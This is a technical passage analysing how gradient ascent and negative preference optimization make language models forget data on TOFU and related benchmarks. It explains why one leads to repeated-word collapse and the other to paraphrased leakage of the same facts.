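Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with several losses, including their own contrastive loss, which compares the correct token's logit with those of the unwanted tokens and leaves out all other logits. The table shows the share of four-token sequences that were repeats when the model always chose the most likely token.

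| Training | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 50.9% |
| Unlikelihood, first stage only | 33.9% |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 14.4% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.8% |
| Human text | 1.1% |

These figures do not show that raising irrelevant tokens caused the remaining repetition. Noise-contrastive estimation, another loss in the comparison, also leaves irrelevant logits alone, yet its repetition rate was 31.8 percent, barely better than the first stage of unlikelihood training, so most of the contrastive loss's advantage must come from something else.

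Jiang and colleagues' results at a higher learning rate are more suggestive. At 0.00001, ten times the rate they finally used, two-stage unlikelihood training produced passages that began normally, broke down into unrelated words and then repeated one of them, such as "blind" or "chin". The contrastive loss did not do this even at 0.0001. However, they show only three such passages and do not track the probabilities of the irrelevant tokens.

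They attribute the breakdown to uncertainty, because late in a continuation the chosen token was only slightly more likely than the others. Squeezing would produce the opposite, a single dominant token. The second stage of unlikelihood training may explain the difference, because it takes its unwanted tokens from the model's own output. A word that becomes dominant and repeats is then penalized too. GA's targets are fixed by the forget set, so if "Romance" replaces "Historical" as the dominant token, no term of the loss lowers its probability.

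### Fading and persistent pushes

For a target token with probability $p$, GA lowers its logit by $1-p$ per unit of step size, and the unlikelihood penalty lowers it by $p$.

| Target's probability | GA | Unlikelihood | Unlikelihood relative to GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | one ninth |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | one 99th |

The unlikelihood penalty has most of its effect while the target is still likely, and at that stage every competitor gains probability. GA pushes hardest once the target is unlikely, when the added probability goes mainly to the leading competitor.

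Five steps on the four-token example, again with $s = 1$, lead to these probabilities:

| Loss | "Historical" (target) | "Romance" | "Science" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.004 | 0.934 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.118 | 0.693 | 0.133 | 0.056 |

GA reached nearly the same distribution as the second row after three steps and then continued past it. The difference grows as the target becomes less probable. If one competitor holds all the remaining probability, reducing the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 takes two GA steps but about 450 unlikelihood steps. The next tenfold reduction takes two more GA steps but about 4,500 more unlikelihood steps.

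In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a loss "token-saturating" if its gradient with respect to a token's logit vanishes as that token's probability approaches zero. The unlikelihood penalty fits this definition. They also classify NPO this way. In the models they examined, NPO's gradient shrinks roughly as $p^\beta$, which is slower than the unlikelihood gradient if $\beta$ is below one.

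A fading push may stop too early for unlearning. Yin and colleagues measured the margin between the target and its strongest competitor at the most uncertain position of each TOFU answer. They tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, and the margin stayed above that of the retrained model in 41 of the 42 combinations. Fine-tuning on just 20 forget examples then brought back much of the rest of the forget set. Fading cannot fully explain these results, because the push does not fade in some of the 14 methods, including GradDiff. The only combination with a margin below the retrained model's was GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, whose general ability had collapsed.

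### What this predicts for long runs

Because GA keeps pushing down the forget text's probability even when it is already low, a long run should have two phases. First, the text becomes very unlikely. After that, its probability hardly changes because it is already close to zero, but the weights keep moving at nearly full speed.

The second phase therefore mostly affects other text. A position elsewhere with a somewhat similar hidden state might receive a tenth of the push. If the target probability at the forget position starts at 0.01, 100 GA steps with $s = 1$ raise the leading competitor's logit at this other position by about 10, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by roughly 22,000. The same number of unlikelihood steps raises it by less than 0.1. Real steps are smaller and hidden states change, but the difference in growth remains. If the same competitor leads at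 many forget positions, a long GA run should make it the top prediction almost everywhere, and the model would then repeat one word.

A retain term can slow this but may not stop it. Training settles only where the forget and retain gradients cancel, and the retain gradient shrinks as the model predicts the retain text better. Because the forget gradient never shrinks, the two can cancel only if the model keeps making errors on the retain text. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that GA produces gibberish even with a retain term.

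Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two losses more directly in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* by swapping one for the other within the same method. They made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn harmful answers with the loss $-\log(1-(1-\epsilon)p)$, which is the unlikelihood penalty with a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps it finite at $p = 1$. They measured damage by a form of perplexity on the retain set, which was 1.75 before unlearning and 1.69 after it. With GA's loss, this perplexity rose to 4.27, while the rate of harmful answers was almost the same (3.6 percent instead of 3.5). With GA's loss and a lower learning rate, perplexity was only 1.92, but 5.1 percent of answers were harmful. The damage therefore depends on step size as well as the loss, as expected if it comes from the total distance that GA moves the weights.

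Pan and colleagues attribute the damage to exploding gradients. They plot the derivative of GA's loss with respect to $p$, which is $1/p$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. But the softmax cancels that growth, so the gradient on any single logit never exceeds one in magnitude, and any explosion must arise further back in the network. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) suggests that because the logit gradient does not approach zero under GA, the weights of the feedforward layers can grow without bound, and the gradients with them.

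The speed of the damage in the second phase also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so when all the gradients shrink together, the updates shrink less. Yin and colleagues report that under GA the margin falls towards minus infinity and general ability collapses within tens of steps.

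## Gradient ascent on TOFU: an answer replaced by one repeated word

If gradient ascent runs for long enough, one word should become the top prediction in almost every context. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example that looks like this in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They used gradient ascent to make the model Llama 3.2 1B forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors, and asked it before and after what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living. The model first answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother was a florist, but after unlearning it repeated the word "always" over and over.

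Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each position, so "always" was the top prediction throughout the answer. It may have had nearly all the probability or only slightly more than the next most likely token. A single answer is also not enough to show that the model responds to every question with the same word.

### Three scores of zero

Probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio were all 0.00 for this answer, the best possible forgetting score on each. Probability was 0.00 because the reference answer had become extremely unlikely, and ROUGE-L was 0.00 because the reference answer does not contain the repeated word, "always". Li and colleagues subtract TOFU's truth ratio from one and replace any negative result with zero, so a score of 0.00 means that the false answers are, on average, about as likely as a paraphrase of the true one, or more likely.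 The false answers and the paraphrase may all have almost no probability, because the ratio depends only on their relative probabilities.

A model retrained without Nakamura would probably score above zero on ROUGE-L, because it would still answer with a sentence about a father and a mother and would share several words with the reference answer. To detect failures like this one, Li and colleagues had another language model rate how natural the answers were from 0 to 5.

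### Likely alternatives gain first

The lost probability probably went first to other likely answers, before the repeated word gained it. Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. They sorted these answers into the most likely 20 percent, the next 40 percent and the remaining 40 percent, then tracked their log-probabilities during GA. The most likely group gained probability at first, as the squeezing effect predicts, but its probability also collapsed later in the run.

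The early rise is more direct evidence of squeezing in unlearning than the DPO experiments of Ren and Sutherland, because GA does not push up any preferred answer. The later fall means other answers must have gained probability. If the less likely groups fell too, the probability must have moved to answers that the original model would almost never have produced, such as a string of "always". Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to GA's overly aggressive updates, which may explain why the alternatives fell but not which answers replaced them.

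### A push that does not fade

Zhang and colleagues gave an early explanation of the collapse in the 2024 paper that introduced NPO. They ran GA on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to the retrained model, improved only briefly. When the task was to forget 1 percent of TOFU's authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. They did not recommend a fixed stopping point, because the best one varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

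Zhang and colleagues attributed the collapse to GA continuing to move the weights after the forget text has become unlikely. They proved that, for a simple two-class classifier, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO.

The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so a step on one example hardly affects the others. It also assumes two classes, so only one competitor can gain probability. The result therefore explains how GA can move the weights so far, but not why many different contexts would end up with the same top word.

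Yin and colleagues plotted the collapse in a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B. They started GA from a copy already unlearned with a variant of NPO, and the retain-set loss rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that gave equal probability to all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.8 per token. If the plotted loss is an average per token, as is usual, the GA model was giving almost all its probability to wrong tokens on the retain text, rather than just being uncertain.

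Their evaluation of a GA-trained model gave a utility of 0.000 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.000 on the forget set. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine measures of performance on other text, so a single measure near zero is enough to bring it to zero. The margin between the target and its strongest competitor is more informative. At the most uncertain position of each forget answer, the target's log-probability averaged about 75 below the competitor's, compared with 4 below in the retrained model. A gap of 75 makes the competitor about $10^{32}$ times as likely as the target. These figures come from a single starting model, while those for the other methods in the comparison are averages over five.

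Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the GA model, like the other models, on 20 forget examples. Its ROUGE-L on the other forget questions rose only to 0.040, compared with 0.348 for a model unlearned with NPO. The low score could mean that GA removed the information, but a model that can no longer form sentences would also score close to zero after such brief training, even if it still encoded the information.

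### Inverse likelihood and the bounded gradient

A second explanation, which Li and colleagues also adopt, concerns a factor in the GA gradient. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient for a target token with probability $p$ as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Wang and colleagues call the factor $1/p$ the inverse confidence and consider it the main cause of the damage to other text, because it gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten.

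This is the same $1/p$ that Pan and colleagues plotted, and the softmax cancels its growth here too. The table shows the two factors for the target's own logit:

| Target's probability | Inverse likelihood $1/p$ | Derivative of $p$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

Between the first row and the last, the inverse likelihood grows 500-fold, but the logit gradient only doubles. The bounded logit gradient and the inverse-likelihood formula are therefore two ways of writing the same quantity. The factor $1/p$ keeps the logit gradient from shrinking toward zero, but doesn't make it grow without bound.

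Wang and colleagues' measurements support this reading. They define the G-effect as the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on a chosen text. A negative value means that an unlearning step raises the next-token loss on that text. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget 5 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU over about 60 steps. The G-effect on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000, and the G-effect on other text followed a similar course. Both were most extreme between steps 20 and 40, then returned to near zero in most of the network.

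On the forget set, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the G-effect is minus the squared length of the gradient. That length peaked at about 590. If the inverse likelihood had determined the gradient's size, the gradient should have stayed very large while the forget tokens remained very unlikely. Its later decline suggests that much of the change in its size came from the rest of the network, which determines how strongly a change in the weights moves the logits.

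The output head was an exception, and its G-effect remained large until the end of the run. The head's gradient is the bounded logit gradient multiplied by the hidden state, so it stays large as long as the hidden state does. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps scaling up the logits, which is a separate way to lower the target's likelihood.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is one and training treats the weight as fixed, the push on the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so the push fades much as it does in unlikelihood training. In their run, the weighting considerably reduced the harm to other text relative to the effect on the forget set. They compare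 the weighting to early stopping, and report that plain GA also did more good than harm when they kept the unlearning mild. Both results are consistent with the harm coming from a push that continues for too long.

### Why one word can win everywhere: a derivation

A persistent push explains a large change in the weights, but a single repeated word requires the pushes from different positions to add up in its favour. The explanation below is a derivation from the softmax gradient, not an experimental finding. It assumes that the model's last hidden states share a common component, so that the hidden state at forget position $t$ is

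$$h_t = c + d_t$$

where $c$ is the same in all contexts and $d_t$ is specific to the position. Suppose also that the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $c$, so that the dot product of any two different hidden states is about $\lVert c\rVert^2$.

One GA step on the output head, summed over all forget positions, changes token $v$'s vector by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta \sum_t \left(p_t(v) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = v]\right) h_t$$

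Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at position $t$, and the bracketed indicator is one if $v$ is the target there and zero otherwise. (Li and colleagues print GA's logit gradient with the opposite sign, which is the sign for ordinary training.) In a new context, the logit of $v$ changes by the dot product of $\Delta w_v$ with the new hidden state:

$$\Delta z_v \approx \eta \lVert c\rVert^2 \left(P_v - n_v\right), \qquad P_v = \sum_t p_t(v)$$

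$P_v$ is the summed predicted probability of $v$ over the forget positions, which is the word's expected count there under the model. $n_v$ is its actual count. The formula no longer depends on the new context, so the word's logit shifts by about the same amount everywhere, including in retain text.

If a word's expected count under the model exceeds its actual count, ordinary training lowers the word's logit in all contexts until the two counts agree. GA reverses the sign of this update, which creates positive feedback. It raises the word's logit in every context, which increases the expected count further. Once a word that is common in the forget text has an expected count below its actual count, GA lowers its logit in every context, and the gap widens.

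At the start of unlearning, the model has memorized the forget set, so the two counts nearly agree and the shared shift is small. Changes specific to each position can then outweigh it, so likely alternative answers could gain first. As GA makes the memorized tokens unlikely, the counts diverge. Many alternative answers use the same names and common words as the reference answer, so a general fall in those words would lower the alternatives too. The word most likely to gain would be plausible at many positions but rare in the forget text. "Always" could be one, since it fits before many verbs.

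### An example with 1,000 positions

Suppose the forget text has 1,000 positions and GA has already erased the memorized answers, so that the model gives each word the same probability at every position. "Always" and "often" each occur once in the text, and "the" occurs 60 times. The model's probabilities are 0.005 for "always", 0.004 for "often" and 0.050 for "the", so the expected numbers of occurrences over the 1,000 positions are 5, 4 and 50.

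Let each step change a word's logit by 0.05 times the difference between its expected and actual counts, and hold the logits of all other words fixed. In the first step, "always" rises by $0.05 \times (5-1) = 0.20$ and "often" by 0.15, while "the" falls by 0.50. The softmax then gives new expected counts, from which the next step follows:

| Steps | "always" | "often" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
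| 1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 15.4 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 388 | 20.0 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 1,000 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

After four steps, "always" still has only about 2 percent of the probability, but three steps later it has nearly all of it. "Often" starts only slightly behind "always" and gains probability until the sixth step, then falls to almost zero. The final jump is abrupt because the steps are large, but "always" would still pull ahead of "often" with smaller steps. To gain probability, a word needs to start with an expected count above its actual count. If the expected count of "always" had been 0.5 instead of 5, it would have lost probability in the first step.

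Training the earlier layers as well adds a second source of feedback. GA moves the hidden state at each forget position towards the vectors of the tokens that the model currently predicts and away from the target's vector. Once "always" is the most likely token at most positions, the hidden states there all move towards its vector and become more alike, so the assumption that they share a common component becomes more accurate as the collapse proceeds.

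### How to test the derivation

Researchers could test the derivation with checkpoints saved during a GA run. From a checkpoint made before the collapse, they could compute $P_v - n_v$ for every token. If the derivation is right, tokens with large positive differences should gain most in unrelated text, and the word that eventually repeats should be among them. The derivation would be wrong for this case if "always" had a negligible expected count shortly before it took over. Rare tokens like those Gu and colleagues found at the top after unlearning would be hard to explain this way. Researchers could make the same comparison of counts for "at", which an unlearned model repeats on KnowUnDo.

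Changing the forget text would be a stronger test. If researchers added many sentences containing "always", the word's actual count would rise, and the model should repeat a different word instead. They could also subtract the average hidden state from each $h_t$ when computing the update to the output head, while keeping the earlier layers fixed. This would remove most of the shared shift, so any remaining collapse should vary more across contexts.

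GradDiff provides another test of the derivation. Its retain term adds a shift of the same form for the retain positions, with the opposite sign. If the two sets have equally many positions, the retain weight $\lambda$ is one, and "always" has become equally likely in both sets, the word's expected counts cancel, leaving only the difference between its actual counts. A retain term should therefore prevent one word from taking over all contexts, although a word could still take over contexts that resemble the forget questions more than the retain questions. A GradDiff model that repeated the same word in answer to both kinds of question would be evidence against the derivation.

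### Repetition during generation

Welleck and colleagues found that language models can also repeat themselves without any unlearning. Each word a model generates becomes part of the context for its next prediction, and a phrase already in the context can become more likely to occur again. The weights stay fixed during this process, whereas the feedback in the derivation works by changing them.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied such loops in Llama models, mainly after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. They also had an unpruned model continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia for 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 26.6 percent of its continuations became repetitive, compared with 5.9 percent with sampling, which draws tokens at random from the likely candidates.

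They then replaced only the first two tokens of each loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive continuations fell to 10.8 percent with greedy decoding and 0.7 percent with sampling. Many loops therefore depended on a few token choices at the start, and the same weights could produce normal text after a small change in the context.

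Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. The chance of staying has a large effect on long repetitions because it compounds at every step. If each step has a 90 percent chance of continuing the loop, the chance of 20 further steps is only 12 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is 82 percent.

In the Nakamura example, "always" is the first word of the answer and does not appear in the question, so earlier repetition cannot explain why the model chose it. Repetition in the context may still have helped keep "always" the most probable word later in the answer, and both kinds of feedback could therefore have contributed to the output.

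Researchers could separate them by giving the GA model the reference answer up to "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a" and checking its next prediction. If "always" is still the top token, training made it the top token without help from earlier repetitions. In that case, replacing the first two words of the repeated answer, as Lee and colleagues did, would probably not restore a normal sentence.

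## Negative preference optimization on TOFU: an answer replaced by its paraphrase

NPO lowers the probability of the same forget answers as GA, but the resulting model can be very different. Li and colleagues also used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU. When asked in which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books, the original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

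The new answer is fluent and states the fact, yet all three scores fell:

| Score | Before NPO | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio (subtracted from one) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

ROUGE-L fell because the new answer shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the old one. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning, meaning that the scores look successful but the model has only reworded the information it was supposed to forget.

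The truth-ratio score of 0.34 is a partial warning sign. It means that TOFU's false answers were on average 0.66 times as likely as its paraphrase of the true answer. The model still favoured the truth, but less than before unlearning, when the false answers were 0.37 times as likely.

### How the push fades

NPO's loss for one forget answer is $(2/\beta)\log(1 + r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. Its derivative with respect to $\log r$ is

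$$\frac{d}{d\log r}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right] = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

The original model does not change during training, so $\log r$ has the same gradient as $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. NPO therefore weights each answer's GA gradient by this derivative.

The weight is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and it drops to 0.02 at $r = 10^{-20}$. A 20-token answer reaches that ratio when each token becomes ten times less likely.

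The table gives the weight for the four values of $\beta$ that Li and colleagues tried. The last column compares how many steps NPO and GA need to reach $r = 10^{-20}$, assuming each GA step lowers the answer's log-probability by the same small amount and each NPO step lowers it by that amount times the weight.

| $\beta$ | Weight at $r = 10^{-3}$ | Weight at $r = 10^{-20}$ | Steps to $r = 10^{-20}$, relative to GA |
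|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 200 million times |
| 1 | 0.002 | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | $10^{18}$ times |

A small $\beta$ makes NPO behave much like GA for most of a run, while a large $\beta$ makes it nearly stop lowering the target's probability after a modest drop. The decline never stops completely. In the two-class proof by Zhang and colleagues, the target's logit falls roughly in proportion to $\log(t)/\beta$ after $t$ steps. In the simple model behind the table, with $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-40}$ takes nearly 100 times as many steps as reaching $10^{-20}$ did, and a normal run ends long before then.

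The Hsiao Yun-Hwa answer appears to have reached this slow stage. Its average token probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, so if it has about 20 tokens, $r$ is near $10^{-24}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would then be about 0.007.

### One weight for the whole answer

NPO computes a single weight from the probability of the complete answer, so the weight can shrink before the informative word becomes unlikely. For a 20-token answer, $r$ reaches $10^{-20}$ if every token becomes ten times less likely, or if five tokens become 10,000 times less likely and the other 15 do not change. If those five tokens are in the author's name and the opening words, "English" could be as likely after "in" as it was before unlearning, even though the weight on the whole answer is only 0.02.

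The softmax gradient makes such uneven falls more likely. GA lowers a target token's logit with a gradient of size $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and almost 1 for a token with a probability near 0. NPO multiplies both gradients by the same weight, so the unlikely token's gradient is still about 20 times as large. At a weight of 0.02, for example, the gradients are 0.001 and almost 0.02.

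NPO's updates can therefore become very small while close alternatives to the original answer hold most of the probability. At the first position, "She" is a natural alternative to the author's name, and the squeezing effect moves probability towards whichever alternative is already most likely. GA would continue updating at full strength, and the accumulated changes would eventually disrupt the alternatives as well. After "She", the context no longer matches the forget answer, so NPO affects later predictions only through shared parameters.

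This account fits the reported answer, but Li and colleagues did not publish token-by-token probabilities for that answer. The average of 0.06 could result from an even fall across all tokens or a steep fall in only a few.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original and unlearned models on the forget set. It exploded under GA but grew slowly and then levelled off under NPO, which is consistent with NPO's updates weakening over time. However, the divergence is little help in identifying which competing tokens gained probability. When the original model gives nearly all its probability to the target token, the divergence at that position is close to minus the logarithm of the target's new probability, whichever tokens hold the rest.

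### The likelihood-band experiment

To find out where the probability went, Li and colleagues used the same beam-searched answers as under GA, in the same three likelihood bands (the top 20 percent, the next 40 and the last 40). They tested whether the answers in the most likely band were close in meaning to the forget answers and whether their probability rose during training, both of which should hold if NPO moves probability to rewordings.

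For the first prediction, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how similar each answer was in meaning to the forget answer. Answers in the most likely band scored highest. Gemini also rated answers from models trained with NPO and from models retrained without the forget set. NPO's answers scored slightly below the most likely band and above the middle one, while the retrained model's answers were considerably less similar. This comparison covers more than one question, so the Hsiao Yun-Hwa answer is probably not a rare exception.

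To test the second prediction, Li and colleagues also tracked each band's log-probability during NPO. The most likely band rose early, as it did under GA, but it kept its gain instead of collapsing. This difference is expected from the fading weight, because NPO barely changes the model by about the stage where GA starts to sharply lower the probabilities of the alternatives.

The judge's instructions leave some doubt about the first result. They define 0 as a completely different meaning and 5 as an identical one, but they also label 0 as failure and 5 as success and describe the task as assessing unlearning. An answer that reveals nothing should therefore get 0 if the judge scores similarity and 5 if it scores unlearning. The order of the bands suggests that the judge mostly scored similarity, since likely answers should resemble the memorized one more than unlikely answers do. But Li and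 colleagues later cite higher similarity scores as evidence that their own remedy, which also pushes down likely alternatives, leaks less. Unless they reversed the scale without saying so, higher similarity would mean that it leaks more.

They also do not say whether they removed the memorized answer from the beam-search results. The original model would normally return that answer first, and leaving it in would raise the top band's similarity score even though it is not a paraphrase.

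### Did the paraphrase gain probability?

An unlearned model can answer with a paraphrase even if the paraphrase has lost probability. Suppose the original model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.67, which is about what an average of 0.98 per token implies for 20 tokens. Let one paraphrase have 0.01 and let thousands of other answers share the remaining 0.32. NPO then reduces the reference answer to almost nothing and halves the paraphrase to 0.005. If no other answer has more than 0.001, the paraphrase is now the most likely answer. (Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely complete answer, but it can produce the same outcome.)

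The sentence "She mainly writes in English" therefore shows only that NPO did not lower this wording's probability enough to prevent it, not that the probability rose. The model can still produce a paraphrase simply because no term of the loss lowers the paraphrase's probability.

The band curves are better evidence of movement, because they compare the same answers before and during unlearning. They support the claim that likely alternatives gained probability as a group, but they do not show how much of the lost probability these alternatives received. For example, if an answer's log-probability rises from −20 to −15, it becomes about 150 times as likely, but its probability is still only 0.0000003. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each band would give their share of the total.

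The curves also do not separate true answers from false ones within a band. "She mainly writes in Mandarin" might also be a likely alternative and could account for part of the rise. To settle the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case, researchers could measure the probability of "She mainly writes in English" in the original model, the NPO model, and a model retrained without the forget set. If the probability is higher after NPO than in the original model, probability moved to this answer. If it is higher after NPO than in the retrained model, the forget set still influences the answer. Either result can occur without the other. A retrained model may also give a paraphrase more probability than the original does, because it has not memorized one exact wording.

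### What a retrained model would guess

This case is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge because a model that never saw Hsiao Yun-Hwa's entry could easily guess English, having learned from other TOFU authors and a great deal of English text. Li and colleagues do not print the retrained model's answer to this question, but they do print answers from four other established unlearning methods, and all four mention English. One of these methods, RMU, disturbs the model's hidden states instead of lowering the probability of the answer, so NPO's shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation for why "English" remains.

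Some of the other NPO examples are weaker still. Asked how a childhood in Taipei inspired Wei-Jun Chen, the model mentions Taipei, but the city was already in the question. Another answer mentions Baghdad, which was also in its question.

A question about the invented author Xin Lee Williams is a harder test. It asks for another book on the theme of "The Town That Drowned". After NPO, the model correctly named "The Village That Vanished", although probability had fallen to 0.17 and ROUGE-L to 0.36. A model could guess the pattern of the title from the question, as the GradDiff model may have done when it answered "The Village That Crumbled". Guessing "Vanished" as well is much less likely, so this answer is better evidence that NPO left the fact in place.

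The size of the model behind these examples is uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute the same NPO answer about Williams, word for word, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in one place and to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in another. Two other NPO answers appear under both models. Different models seldom produce the same sentences, so at least one label is probably wrong.

Their benchmark scores complicate the picture further. They combine four measures into a memorization score, in which higher values mean more forgetting. One of the four is the probability of TOFU's paraphrase of the true answer. The table compares NPO with the retrained model:

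| Authors to forget | 1B: NPO / retrained | 3B: NPO / retrained | 8B: NPO / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.32 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

At the 10 percent setting, which the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case uses, NPO matches the retrained model almost exactly. If much of the probability had moved to TOFU's paraphrases, NPO's score should have been lower, unless the other three measures offset the drop. But each TOFU paraphrase is one fixed sentence, and the model can give that sentence a low probability while still stating the fact in a shorter one. This would explain why the judge found more leakage in the generated answers than this score indicates.

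NPO shows a different pattern on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles. Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on continuing the articles word for word and on answering questions about them. After NPO, the model scored 0.29 on continuation, compared with 0.20 for the retrained model, and 0.33 on question answering, compared with 0.32. It retained more of the wording than of the facts, which is the reverse of spurious unlearning. However, both tests measure word overlap, so they could miss paraphrased facts.

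How serious a surviving paraphrase is depends on the reason for unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) also separate suppression from deeper changes to a model's internal representations. They consider suppression sufficient against verbatim extraction of copyrighted text, but not for personal data. NPO's answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would pass a test for verbatim copying, but the personal fact isn't even suppressed, because the model states it when asked the original question.

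### Paraphrase, wrong fact or gibberish

NPO can also have the opposite effect, keeping the form of the sentence but changing the fact. When Zhang and colleagues applied NPO with a retain term to Llama 2 7B, the model answered forget questions in sentences that resembled the originals but contained wrong facts, and it answered other questions fluently and correctly. They attribute this to the retain term preserving the form of an answer while NPO removes its specific content. The two studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so these settings do not explain the difference. However, the studies used different models, and both sets of answers are selected examples.

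NPO can also damage a model as badly as GA does. When Gu and colleagues ran NPO on Zephyr, the model lost nearly all its correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Li and colleagues also ran NPO on Zephyr, with a retain term and for only 125 steps, and its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 58 to 44 percent, a substantial drop but well short of collapse. The tests differed, but results this far apart suggest that the training settings matter as much as the choice of loss.

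The value of $\beta$ is one such setting. Li and colleagues do not report which of the four values in the table they used for the Hsiao Yun-Hwa answer. At 0.05, the push would still have had more than a tenth of its initial strength when the answer reached its final probability. At 0.5 or 1, it would have nearly vanished long before then, and training on other examples would have had to cause the rest of the drop in probability.

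The contrast between "always" and a fluent paraphrase may owe at least as much to the retain term as to NPO's weight. Zhang and colleagues varied the retain term's weight from 0 to 5 while forgetting 10 percent of TOFU. General performance rose throughout, while forget quality, the similarity to the retrained model, rose up to a weight of 2 but was lower at 5. GradDiff keeps GA's forget term at full weight throughout training but adds a retain term, and the model trained with it still answered, "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English."

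The retain term also affects how Adam scales its steps. If NPO is the only loss and the weights of all forget answers fall to 0.02, Adam can restore much of the lost step size, so training continues more like GA than you would expect from the weights. With a retain term, the retain gradients help set the scale, so the forget gradients become small relative to them. NPO without a retain term, with a small $\beta$ and a long run, should therefore be the most likely to end in gibberish. In both TOFU studies, the learning rate also declined steadily after the first pass through the data, which would slow changes to the model late in training whatever the loss.

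The reported results also depend on model size and on how settings were chosen. When used to forget 10 percent of TOFU, NPO lowered a combined score for general performance and fluency from 0.71 to 0.58 in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.73 to 0.70 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues chose NPO's $\beta$ and retain weight using a score that rises with both forgetting and performance, which favours settings that keep the model fluent. GA has no such settings, so they did not tune it this way.

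## Top candidates and layer-by-layer predictions on KnowUnDo

The TOFU answers show which words an unlearned model produces, but not which other tokens were nearly as likely. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning, and examines which tokens the middle layers gave high probability.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B on KnowUnDo's invented authors, then used GA and NPO to make the models unlearn the private details. Every run included a retain term, either the ordinary loss on the retain set, which turns GA into GradDiff, or a KL term, which penalizes any change in the model's whole next-token distribution on the retain texts. For the candidate-token and layer-by-layer analyses and the precision test, they combined the ordinary retain loss with SURE, a method that updates only the parts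 of the network with the largest forget-loss gradients.

The KnowUnDo test questions come from a separate validation set. The original models had learned the answers to these questions too, but the unlearning runs apparently used only the training questions. Much of the change on the test questions must therefore have come through shared parameters.

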